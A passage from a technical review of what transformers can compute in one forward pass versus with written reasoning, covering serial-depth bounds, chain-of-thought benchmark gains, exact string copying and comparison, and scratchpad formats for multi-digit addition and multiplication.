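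At real model sizes, however, the theorem does not apply. For two layers and a million tokens, the exponent is 1/256 and the right side is about 1.06. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads with vectors of 128 numbers, so at 16 bits its *Hdp* is 65,536. The theorem would guarantee that a two-layer network with those dimensions fails only on texts of about 10^1233 tokens or more. Even for one layer, the formula requires about 10^77 tokens, whereas the older theorem needed two lists of about 5,300 entries. The general proof is very imprecise, so its huge thresholds are little help in predicting where real models begin to fail.

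Upper limits on depth are also loose. Using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that the longest chain of elementary operations in Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B is at most 21,235 operations long for a text of 256,000 tokens. DiffusionGemma, which improves its text over up to 48 rounds, has a similar bound of 23,571 if its intermediate drafts count as readable text. If they don't, the bound is many times higher, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

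### Serial depth on benchmarks

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for signs of a depth limit in ordinary benchmarks. He compared direct answers with traces of up to 2,048 tokens in Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. He publicly registered his predictions in May 2026, after seeing some results for the smallest model. He first presented them as consequences of the theorem by Chen and colleagues. He later calculated that, for his models, the theorem would require texts of at least 10^(10^34) tokens, and kept it only as motivation.

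Kurtulush expected traces to help on mathematics, where each calculation uses earlier results, and to be useless or harmful on questions that mostly require recall:

| Benchmark | Content | Change in accuracy with a trace, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
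| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | −29, +9 and +23 |

The prediction for mathematics held in all three models. Memorised answers do not explain the gain, because it was about as large on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers. Kurtulush predicted that traces would lower accuracy on MMLU, but accuracy rose slightly in every model. Kurtulush also predicted the largest gain on GSM8K, but the gain there was indistinguishable from the gain on MATH.

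On HumanEval, the trace helped the largest model and badly hurt the smallest, and Kurtulush does not explain why. The "direct" condition there allowed 256 tokens of code, so it did not test what a single forward pass can do, because a model can write an intermediate value into one line of code and use it in the next.

Sorting GSM8K by the number of calculations in each problem gives a closer look at depth. These are the results for the largest model:

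| Calculations | Problems | Correct, direct answer | Correct, with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

A limit on serial depth would produce a sharp fall like the one after three calculations. But problems with more calculations may also have longer texts and more numbers to track, so bandwidth could contribute. The first row is harder to explain by depth alone. A 64-layer network has room for one calculation, yet the model got almost half of these problems wrong when it answered directly. The more likely causes of those errors are how the model had learned to read word problems and how reliably it did arithmetic without writing anything down.

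Kurtulush reports a similar decline on MATH, from 46 to 15 per cent, and on HumanEval. The HumanEval figures for direct answers can't be right as they stand, because they average about 16 per cent when weighted by the number of tasks, while he reports 62 per cent overall for the same model and condition.

He also reports a correlation of 0.66 between serial depth and the gain from a trace, across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But he gave each benchmark one of only two depth values, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between mathematics and recall. His finer classification of the benchmarks by type of computation also failed a check in which a separate language model classified individual questions. The model's agreement with his classification had a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and his target was 0.7. On ARC-Challenge, the two agreed on only 1.5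 per cent of questions.

Traces also give a model more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that his comparison cannot separate this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. Replacing the calculations with meaningless filler, such as the rows of dots Amiri and colleagues used for parity, would help distinguish the two effects.

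## Can a model copy and compare long strings exactly?

To copy a string, a model looks up one earlier token for every token it writes. Lookups are among the easy operations in the bandwidth model, and a trace that rewrites a machine's whole tape after every step consists almost entirely of them. Knowing which token to look up is harder, because different parts of a long string can resemble each other.

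### Copying by matching

When copying a string, a model can find its place by position or by content. Suppose the text contains a string of 40 tokens, then a marker, then the copy. Each token in the original is 41 places before the matching token in the copy, so the model can count back 41 places every time. But this distance changes with the length of the string. To copy by content, the model finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and writes the token that came next there.

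The table shows this method on the string "abcabd". It assumes that a start marker comes before both the original and the copy, and that the model treats the two markers as the same token.

| Written so far | Last two tokens | Next in the original | Last three tokens | Next in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a, b | c or d | start, a, b | c |
| abc | b, c | a | a, b, c | a |
| abca | c, a | b | b, c, a | b |
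| abcab | a, b | c or d | c, a, b | d |

Two-token matching fails in the first and last rows because "ab" occurs twice. If the model picks d in the first row, it writes "abd" and skips half the string. If it picks c in the last row, it writes "abcabc" and may keep repeating "abc". Matching three tokens resolves both cases, but a string with a longer repeat would need a longer match.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy in this way. In the first layer, each position collects the *n* tokens before it. In the second, attention selects the position whose collected tokens match the last *n* tokens written, and the network outputs the token at that position. The copy is correct as long as no run of *n* tokens occurs twice in the original.

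For a random string of *L* tokens drawn from an alphabet of *D*, the chance of such a repeat is less than *L*² / *D*ⁿ. With 300 random letters, this limit is about 20 per cent for matches of four letters and less than 1 per cent for five. Each extra letter in the match allows a string about five times as long at the same risk, so a small network can copy very long random strings. The formula does not cover ordinary text and computer code, which repeat themselves much more than random letters do.

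Trained language models contain attention heads that perform the one-token version of this search. At each position, one head stores the preceding token. A later head, called an induction head, looks for a position whose stored token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, disabled the induction heads in several models and found that they could no longer copy strings of distinct tokens properly. In fine-tuned models, accuracy fell to zero. Copying backwards requires heads that look up the preceding token, and disabling those hardly affected forward copying.

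### Models with a fixed memory

A state-space model keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read instead of storing vectors it can search. When asked to copy a string, it can produce at most one output for each possible state of that memory. A 10-bit memory has 1,024 states, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model must copy more than 94 per cent of them incorrectly. Jelassi and colleagues show that, in general, the model needs roughly as many bits of memory as the string contains to copy at least half of all random strings correctly. A transformer avoids this limit because it stores vectors for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text.

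Real state-space models have memories much larger than 10 bits. A memory of a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the proof alone does not show that these models will fail at ordinary lengths. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers and Mamba, a well-known state-space model, with about 160 million parameters each. Mamba needed 100 times as many training examples as the transformers to learn to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. When the models had trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

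Another experiment in the paper separates memory from other possible causes of Mamba's errors. The model saw a string and a short key taken from it, and had to output the letters that followed the key in the string. When the key came after the string, Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training, because it had to remember the whole string without knowing which part it would need. When the key came first, Mamba could ignore everything except the key and the letters after it, and it handled longer strings perfectly.

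The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained with the same data and tokenizer. The prompt contained two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although Mamba was slightly better at predicting text in general.

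Natural text is easier to remember than random letters because a language model can guess much of it. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of each passage. Both kinds of model got worse, but Mamba's accuracy fell more, and its largest version could not copy any of the shuffled 300-token passages. The large Mamba models may have had enough memory to store these passages, so memory size is probably only part of the explanation. Training may also have failed to teach them to store text exactly.

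The counting argument holds however a model updates its memory, so it also applies to newer state-space designs. A larger memory raises the length at which copying must fail but doesn't remove the limit. Hybrid models, which combine state-space layers with attention, can avoid the limit if their attention layers keep vectors for the whole text, though they still have to learn the matching. Jelassi and colleagues recommended research on such designs. Zubić and colleagues tested one hybrid, Jamba, on multiplying four-digit by three-digit numbers. It got 17 per cent right, compared with about 27 per cent for GPT-4. Multiplication requires much more than copying, so the result is weak evidence of how well hybrids copy.

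### Longer strings and repeated passages

A transformer needs some way to tell the order of tokens, called a positional encoding, and this strongly affects how well it copies strings longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues compared four:

| Encoding | How it works | Copying after training on up to 50 letters |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position | Much worse than ALiBi and NoPE |
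| ALiBi | Lowers attention to a token in proportion to its distance | Gradual decline |
| NoPE | No positional encoding | Gradual decline |
| Hard-ALiBi | Some heads see only the last few tokens, others see everything without positions | Almost perfect up to 1,000 letters |

Hard-ALiBi suits copying by content. The heads with a short attention window can collect the last few tokens, and the other heads can search for a match at any distance. Neither step requires the model to identify a distance that didn't occur in training.

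To test whether their model copied by content, Jelassi and colleagues gave it strings in which one run of letters occurred twice. Repeated runs of up to four letters did not reduce accuracy, but runs of five or more did. A program that matches five letters made similar errors. The model had evidently learned a general copying method, but one with a fixed match length.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that the tasks a transformer will learn well enough to handle longer inputs are those with a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) explain the concern that programs that do arithmetic on positions, such as counting back 41 places for a string of 40 tokens, may not carry over to longer inputs.

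Veitsman and colleagues study copying using a related language, C-RASP. If every token in the string is different, a C-RASP program for copying exists, and a transformer should be able to copy longer strings than it trained on. If tokens can repeat, no such program exists, and a transformer would be expected to fail on longer strings. The first prediction rests on a theorem that assumes an idealised form of training, while the second rests only on experiments.

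Jelassi and colleagues' result does not contradict the negative half, even though letters must repeat many times in a string of 1,000. They tested random strings, where runs of five or more letters rarely repeat, while C-RASP has to allow for every possible string. Hard-ALiBi also falls outside the theorem, which covers only transformers that number their positions or have no positional encoding. So repeated letters are a serious obstacle only when they form a repeated passage longer than the run of letters the model matches.

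Veitsman and colleagues examined whether pretraining on huge amounts of text removes the problem. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with up to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. All the models copied the strings forwards almost perfectly, whether or not the strings contained repeats. The models also copied passages from recent scientific papers without error.

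Errors appeared in paragraphs of about 500 tokens of shuffled Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. Veitsman and colleagues called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph. Nearly every error began at an ambiguous token. Some errors were small, while others started long insertions from which the model never recovered, much like the loop in "abcabc". Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary, so ambiguous tokens are probably common, and many errors would begin at one by chance. Still, the pattern fits a model that loses its place because it relies on too short a match. The scientific papers also contain many repeated words, but their meaning gives the model another way to predict the next word.

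In a sharper test, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect when all tokens were different and dropped when they could repeat, as C-RASP predicts. The test covered only one old model, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for models whose training already includes very long texts.

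*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in several newer models. After fine-tuning on random strings of up to 50 tokens, the models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to limited numerical precision. A network that rounds its numbers can distinguish only finitely many prompts, and if it always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to one output. The network therefore cannot output most sufficiently long strings, whatever the prompt.

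Their experiments support this theory for very short prompts. They searched for one to five vectors that would make an unchanged model output a chosen text. The longest text they could obtain grew in proportion to the number of vectors and was longer for book passages than for random tokens. The simplest version of their formula overestimated this growth by a factor of about 8 to 20.

In copying, however, the prompt contains the whole string and grows with it. The formula for prompts of any length puts the limit in proportion to

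(1 + 4*r*/*ε*)^*d*

where *d* is the length of the vectors, *r* their greatest size and *ε* the smallest difference the network can register. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 10³⁰⁰ tokens even if the expression in brackets is only 2. This cannot explain failures on strings that fit in a context window. The likelier cause is that the models trained only on short strings, especially as Jelassi and colleagues' model copied strings 20 times longer than any in its training.

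In practice, tokenisation also makes strings harder to compare, because a tokeniser usually joins several letters into one token and may split the same letters differently in another context. If it splits "abcabd" into "abc" and "abd" in one place but into "ab", "cab" and "d" in another, the model cannot match the two copies token by token. Veitsman and colleagues put spaces between the characters so that each became a separate token. A model can also space out the characters in its own trace if it knows which letters each token contains.

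The model can also number the characters. In "1a 2b 3c 4a 5b 6d", the labels distinguish the two occurrences of "ab", so even a short match is enough. Hou and colleagues mention such labels as an established aid in teaching addition. If the input has no labels, the model must add them itself, which requires copying the string correctly once while counting.

### Comparing two strings

Comparison is easy in the bandwidth model because any one mismatch is enough to tell two strings apart. Suppose the input is "cats|cars" and the cut falls after "cats|c". In Schnabel and colleagues' method, the one-bit message indicates that the part of the second string before the cut contains no mismatch. Attention then compares each remaining letter of the first string with its partner after the cut and marks the t because its partner is r.

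This construction assumes that attention can already match each letter with its partner. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows how a two-layer network can do this matching. In the first layer, each position in the second string looks up its partner in the first string and compares the two. The second layer then attends evenly to all positions to detect any mismatch.

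To look up a partner, the network needs a recognisable label for each position. Bhattamishra and colleagues use vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, because a short vector has room for a great many of these. Their labels have a similarity of at least 3/4 with themselves and at most 1/4 with each other. Attention multiplies the similarities by a factor *η* before turning them into weights, so the right position among *N* others receives a weight of at least

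*e*^(3*η*/4) / (*e*^(3*η*/4) + *N* *e*^(*η*/4))

For this to reach 3/4, *η* must be at least 2 ln(3*N*), which is about 16 for a thousand positions and 30 for a million. The required value grows slowly, but a network that has learned an *η* large enough for short strings may still spread its attention too thinly over long ones.

The second layer has the same difficulty as a network computing majority, because one token changes an average less as the string grows. Attention could instead give mismatches more weight, but with a fixed score advantage, that weight also shrinks as the string grows. If a single mismatch scores 5 points higher than each match, it gets 60 per cent of the attention among 100 positions and 1.5 per cent among 10,000. Long strings that differ in only one place are therefore the hardest to tell apart. Meyer and colleagues mention earlier work in which transformers had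 trouble copying sequences that were almost identical or that alternated between two symbols.

Large models such as GPT-5.2 can still compare strings of moderate length in a direct answer. State-space models have the same memory problem as in copying, because they have to store the first string until the second arrives. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that their memory must grow in proportion to the string's length, as must the size of a one-layer transformer. Zubić and colleagues prove that a state-space model with fixed precision can recognise only what a finite automaton can, and no finite automaton can check whether a string's two halves are identical for strings of every length.

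Counting the differences between two strings is harder than detecting one. If the first is a string of bits and the second is all zeros, they differ exactly where the first has a one. Deciding whether they differ in more than half their positions is then the majority problem, which is hard for a model with bounded bandwidth.

A model can avoid both difficulties by writing out the comparison letter by letter. For "cats" and "cars", the trace might be "1 c c 0, 2 a a 0, 3 t r 1, 4 s s 1", where the last number in each group is the count of differences so far. To write each group, the model needs one letter from each string and the previous count. It records each mismatch in a written token, so the length of the strings no longer dilutes it, and the final count gives both answers. For two strings of 500 letters, this takes about 2,000 tokens instead of one.

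The written check is a copying task, because the model reproduces both strings in alternation. If it loses its place in a repeated passage, it will report differences that do not exist or miss real ones. Numbering the positions helps only if the model can find, for example, the 347th letter of an unnumbered string.

Comparing strings position by position fails when a letter is missing. "abcabd" and "bcabd" differ by one deletion, but they mismatch at all five positions where both have a letter. To align the strings again, the model would have to consider many possible shifts. Veitsman and colleagues faced this problem when scoring their models' copies, and used the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a standard method for aligning sequences. For two texts of 500 tokens, the algorithm fills in a table of about 250,000 cells. A single pass can plausibly determine whether two texts are the same, but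 listing every insertion and deletion takes much more computation.

### Computing by copying

Exact copying is also the basis of a general way to break down computations. In the Turing Programs of Hou and colleagues, every step copies the previous step's text with a small change. This is how one of their models adds 4,324 and 139:

| Text of the step | What the step does |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | Repeats the input |
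| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 is left over |
| 4463 | Gives the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits that the current step adds. The brackets contain the carry and the result so far. Each step drops the digits it no longer needs, so the next pair is always at the end of the two numbers.

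Hou and colleagues trained transformers with 150 million parameters on sums of up to 50 digits, using the Hard-ALiBi positional encoding. On sums of 100 digits, the transformers were right 98 per cent of the time, although results varied considerably between training runs. They did much worse with other positional encodings, or when they had to answer without intermediate steps. At test time they could attend to only the last 500 tokens, so they had to work from recent steps without the start of the trace. The method also worked for multiplying numbers of up to 100 digits by one- or three-digit numbers, with about 97 per cent accuracy, and for fitting a line to data by repeated small corrections.

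To test the method more generally, Hou and colleagues trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly, even when it was two to three times longer than any in training. But they predicted only one step at a time, so the experiment does not show that a model could simulate such a machine for many steps.

Hou and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out Turing Programs by matching the last *n* symbols instead of doing arithmetic on positions. The proof requires that the machine never repeats a run of *n* symbols, which rules out many simple machines. A tape of 1,000 zeros and ones must repeat some run unless *n* is at least 10, and a tape full of zeros repeats much longer runs. Schnabel and colleagues' tape-copying construction handles such tapes, but only by relying on exact positions.

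Making every step a near-copy also makes the trace much longer. In the format above, adding two 100-digit numbers takes roughly 15,000 tokens, while the answer written from right to left has at most 101 digits. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that traces this long may not be useful in practice, and present their results mainly as evidence that a transformer can learn an algorithm that works on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

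## How finely must multi-digit arithmetic be split?

If a model writes a sum from right to left, it can compute each digit in one forward pass. Hou and colleagues' Turing Programs are much longer and split the work further, which may still make it easier to learn. Multiplication is harder because the digits of the answer are not easy to compute even when written from right to left.

### Four ways to write a sum

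*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* compares four formats for adding numbers of up to three digits. The researchers trained a six-layer, 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch, with one token per character. The table shows 128 + 367 in each format and the number of training examples needed for perfect accuracy.

| Format | What the model writes | Hardest computation for one token | Examples needed | Tokens per example |
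|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | First digit, which can depend on all six input digits | About 85% correct after 10,000 | 13 |
| Reverse | 594 | One column: two digits and a carry | 2,500 to over 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | Digit and carry for each column, then 495 | One column, with the carry already written | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Remaining digits, column sum (such as 2 + 6 + 1 = 9), carry and answer so far | One short sum with its digits side by side | 1,000 | 281 |

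The range for the reverse format comes from two experiments in the paper that don't quite agree.

Showing the work in more detail reduces the number of training examples the model needs but makes each one longer. The model needed about 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of training text in the reverse format, 128,000 with the simplified scratchpad and 281,000 with the detailed one. For this small model, splitting the work more finely than one column per token increased the amount of training text it needed.

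Pretrained models gave a different result. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, got 0.3 per cent of sums right in the plain format, 6.3 per cent in the reversed format, 0.6 per cent with the simplified scratchpad and 99.8 per cent with the detailed scratchpad. Ada is much larger than the six-layer model, so its low scores don't show that adding one column is too much for a single forward pass. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model first has to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers.

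The scratchpad's contents are not always essential. The researchers also trained the small model on simplified scratchpads with random digits or carries, followed by the correct answer. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, so it must have learned to compute the answer from the two numbers and ignore the false steps.

A detailed trace can also contain one step that is much harder than the rest. The researchers tried two scratchpads for subtraction. One subtracts column by column and corrects a negative result at the end, so that 128 − 367 becomes −300 + 61 = −239. The other first compares the two numbers and swaps them if the second is larger. It did considerably worse, and most of its errors came from the comparison, while the column steps were correct.

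The same problem affects square roots. The scratchpad uses Newton's method, which improves a guess *x* for the square root of *s* by computing

½(*x* + *s*/*x*)

With *s* = 2.7175 and a guess of 1.8587, the next guess is 1.6603. The model has to write this number directly, although computing it requires dividing by a five-digit number, adding and halving. For sine, the steps are the terms of the series *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − …, which involve powers of a long decimal.

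These steps hardly helped the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, which gave exactly the right square root 4.6 per cent of the time with the scratchpad and 0.7 per cent without it. On sine, it scored 10.3 per cent with the scratchpad and 11.0 per cent without. It had only 1,000 training examples for each task, which the paper considers too few, so the difficulty of the steps is not the only possible cause of these poor results. Long division would break up the square-root step further, but would make the trace longer.

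### Looking ahead for carries

A model that writes a sum from the left needs every digit of both numbers only in the worst case. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to nine, and two random digits add up to nine one time in ten. Looking one column ahead settles the carry 90 per cent of the time, two columns 99 per cent and three columns 99.9 per cent. A model that looks ahead a short distance can write most random sums in the usual order and still fail on 4,444 + 5,555, where the digits in every column add up to nine.

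Many tokenisers put several digits into one token, which makes each step larger. With three-digit tokens, a model can add two 15-digit numbers in five steps instead of 15. But each step has to handle any of a million possible pairs of tokens, instead of a hundred pairs of digits. In multiplication, combining two tokens means multiplying two three-digit numbers.

Tokenisers also usually split numbers from the left, as Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. In 12,345 + 678, three-digit tokens from the left are 123, 45 and 678. The digits that line up with 678 are 345, which are spread over two tokens, so the model has to separate the digits within tokens before it can add them. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* avoided this in GPT-2 by putting spaces between the digits, and the model then learned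 addition well.

Kreitner and colleagues instead put a whole number into a single token. They first examine an existing encoding, FoNE, which represents a number like a set of clock hands that turn at different speeds as the number grows. To add two numbers, the network only has to add the angles of matching hands, with no carries. Multiplication has no such shortcut, because each hand of the result depends on many hands of both inputs.

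Their own encoding, BitTokens, uses the binary format that ordinary computers use to store decimals. They report that with it, even small language models learned basic arithmetic nearly perfectly. So whether a long calculation fits in one pass depends partly on how the numbers are encoded, and a limit measured with ordinary digit tokens may not apply to other encodings.

### The digits of a product

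Suppose *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on are the digits of one number, counted from zero at the right, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on are those of the other. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the following method for digit *k* of the product:

*s*ₖ = the sum of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*

*t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + the carry from column *k* − 1

Digit *k* is the last digit of *t*ₖ, and the remaining digits of *t*ₖ are the carry to the next column. For 4,738 × 2,956, this gives:

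| *k* | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8×6 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 8×5, 3×6 | 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8×9, 3×5, 7×6 | 129 | 6 | 135 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 8×2, 3×9, 7×5, 4×6 | 102 | 13 | 115 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 3×2, 7×9, 4×5 | 89 | 11 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7×2, 4×9 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×2 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

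The product is 14,005,528. Digit 3 depends on ten digit products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which affect it through the carry. Digit 6 depends on all 16.

When adding two numbers, a model can work out the last carry from the previous column and the digit already written there. This doesn't work for a long product, because the carries can exceed nine. In column 2, the digit products add up to 129 and the written digit is 5, so the carry into that column must end in 6. It could be 6 or 16, and the model needs at least a rough value for column 1 to tell which. So most of the earlier products still matter even when the answer is reversed. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* likewise found that reversing the answer was not particularly effective for two-digit multiplication.

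Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to write products of four-digit numbers directly, with the digits of every number in reverse order. It got less than 1 per cent right, and a 12-layer model did no better. But a second two-layer model, which learned to do without written steps through a different training method, got every product right. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly, but ordinary training fails to teach it.

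### Splitting the product

The usual way to split a product is to multiply the first number by one digit of the second at a time, and to keep a running total:

| Partial product | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4,738 × 6 | 28,428 | 28,428 |
| 4,738 × 50 | 236,900 | 265,328 |
| 4,738 × 900 | 4,264,200 | 4,529,528 |
| 4,738 × 2,000 | 9,476,000 | 14,005,528 |

In multiplication by one digit, the carry is never more than 8, so the model can work it out from the previous column's digit product and the digit already written there. Take the hundreds digit of 4,738 × 6. In the tens column, 3 × 6 = 18 and the model has written 2, so the carry into the tens was 4, the total was 22 and the carry into the hundreds is 2. The model adds this 2 to 7 × 6 = 42, gets 44 and writes 4. If the model writes from right to left, two products of single digits are enough for each token, however long the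 number is.

A finer trace writes out every digit product and adds it to a total for its column. Column 3 starts from the carry of 13 and becomes "8×2=16, 29; 3×9=27, 56; 7×5=35, 91; 4×6=24, 115". The last total gives both the digit, 5, and the next carry, 11. These are the approximate costs if every digit and sign is one token:

| What the model writes | Tokens for 4,738 × 2,956 | Most that one token requires |
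|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 | All 16 digit products and their carries |
| One-digit multiplications with running totals | 50 | Two digit products, or one column of a sum |
| Digit products with running totals | 170 | One entry in the times table, or one short sum |

For *n*-digit numbers, the second format takes about 3*n*² tokens and the third about 10*n*². Two 15-digit numbers would take about 700 tokens in the second format and 2,300 in the third. Both formats keep the work per token small as the numbers grow. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) makes a similar comparison for memory, which grows with the square of the number of digits if the model multiplies directly but stays roughly constant if it writes out the steps.

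Multi-digit arithmetic also requires finding the right digits. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) therefore trains a model on four separate skills for products such as 5,847 × 2: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting the digit at a given place, and putting a digit in front of a number. The last two involve no arithmetic, but an error in either makes the product wrong. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a model that had learned three-digit addition with detailed scratchpads dropped a digit from each four-digit number, then added the shortened numbers correctly.

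Two 2023 papers had already favoured steps of about this size. In *Goat*, Liu and Low fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on arithmetic. They sorted the tasks into those the model could learn to answer directly, including multiplication by one digit and addition, and those it had to decompose, including products of two longer numbers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues found that models did badly when they multiplied larger numbers directly. Models fine-tuned on scratchpads succeeded on sizes seen in training but failed on larger ones.

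### The order in which models learn digits

Small steps help only if the model learns them in training. Bai and colleagues tracked how the model that failed learned each digit of the product. It learned digits 0, 1 and 7 first and digit 2 later, but never digits 3 to 6. The rightmost digits depend on few digit-by-digit products, and a rough estimate of the two numbers is often enough to get the leftmost digit. The middle digits depend on more of these products, and a rough estimate is not enough to get them.

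*Shattered Compositionality* found a similar pattern when a small transformer multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The model learned the units digit early, but it learned the other digits from left to right, even though computing them from right to left would have made each one a small step.

Its experiments on adding four numbers also complicate the case for reversed answers. The higher digits improved before the units in both the plain and reversed formats, and the model learned faster overall with the plain one. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* found that models adding two numbers learned faster with the reversed format. The difference may come from the number of addends or from the data, since the newer study used a million randomly drawn sums, while the older one used at most 10,000 and balanced them by length and number of carries.

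The newer paper explains the learning order by how much one input digit reveals about one output digit. The leading digit of an input makes some leading digits of the sum more likely than others. A single units digit reveals nothing about the units digit of the sum, which remains equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Once the model has partly learned the higher digits and their carries, it can find further clues about the lower digits in the data.

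To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random one. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, with error rates near the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The same happened when the answers were correct but the training loss left out the thousands digit. This is good evidence that the leading digit helps the model learn the others, even in the reversed format, where it comes last and is not needed to compute them.

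### A different layout

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication looks difficult only because models receive the two numbers as a line of digits. Wei arranges two binary numbers in a grid, where the cell in row *i* and column *j* contains *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, so all products with the same *i* + *j* end up in the same row. Carries move down that column one cell at a time. Updating a cell requires information only from its immediate neighbours.

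A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, including pairs of 4,096-bit numbers. The experiment shows that a model can multiply without combining distant digits in one step.

The grid does not make direct answers any easier. Each digit of the product still depends on the same digit products, and the grid only spreads the work over more steps, about 4,100 for the longest numbers. It also contains all the digit products from the start, so the network never has to find and pair the digits itself.

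The grid layout alone was not enough for other networks. Wei gave the same grid to small transformers and a version of Mamba. They learned to predict a single step perfectly, but accuracy fell to zero when he applied their steps repeatedly to larger grids. He attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid.

A language model could write the grid out as text, but this would take many tokens. For two 16-bit numbers, which have at most five decimal digits, the grid has 512 cells and takes 18 steps, so writing out every cell at every step would use about 9,000 tokens. Computing the same product in decimal, using one-digit multiplications with running totals, would need about 75.

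### How reasoning models multiply

Reasoning models can multiply fairly long numbers, but they use far more tokens than these formats require. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all the models added well, with or without long reasoning. Models without long reasoning multiplied very poorly, and on average none got more than about 60 per cent of a result's digits right before the first error. Multiplication scores improved only when models could write many reasoning tokens.

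The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial systems complied, so they treat these scores as upper limits. The numbers also varied in length, so the overall scores don't show how accurate any model was on products of two 15-digit numbers.

Other tests show no single number of digits up to which reasoning models are reliable. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in all 30 attempts. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 28, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specifically to reason, succeeded in only four. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with problems of up to ten digits. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ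 widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines arithmetic load as the total number of digits in both numbers multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Accuracy in several families of models fell as the load rose, often to nearly zero above 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. This is far below o1's result, which may be partly because the models wrote different amounts before answering.

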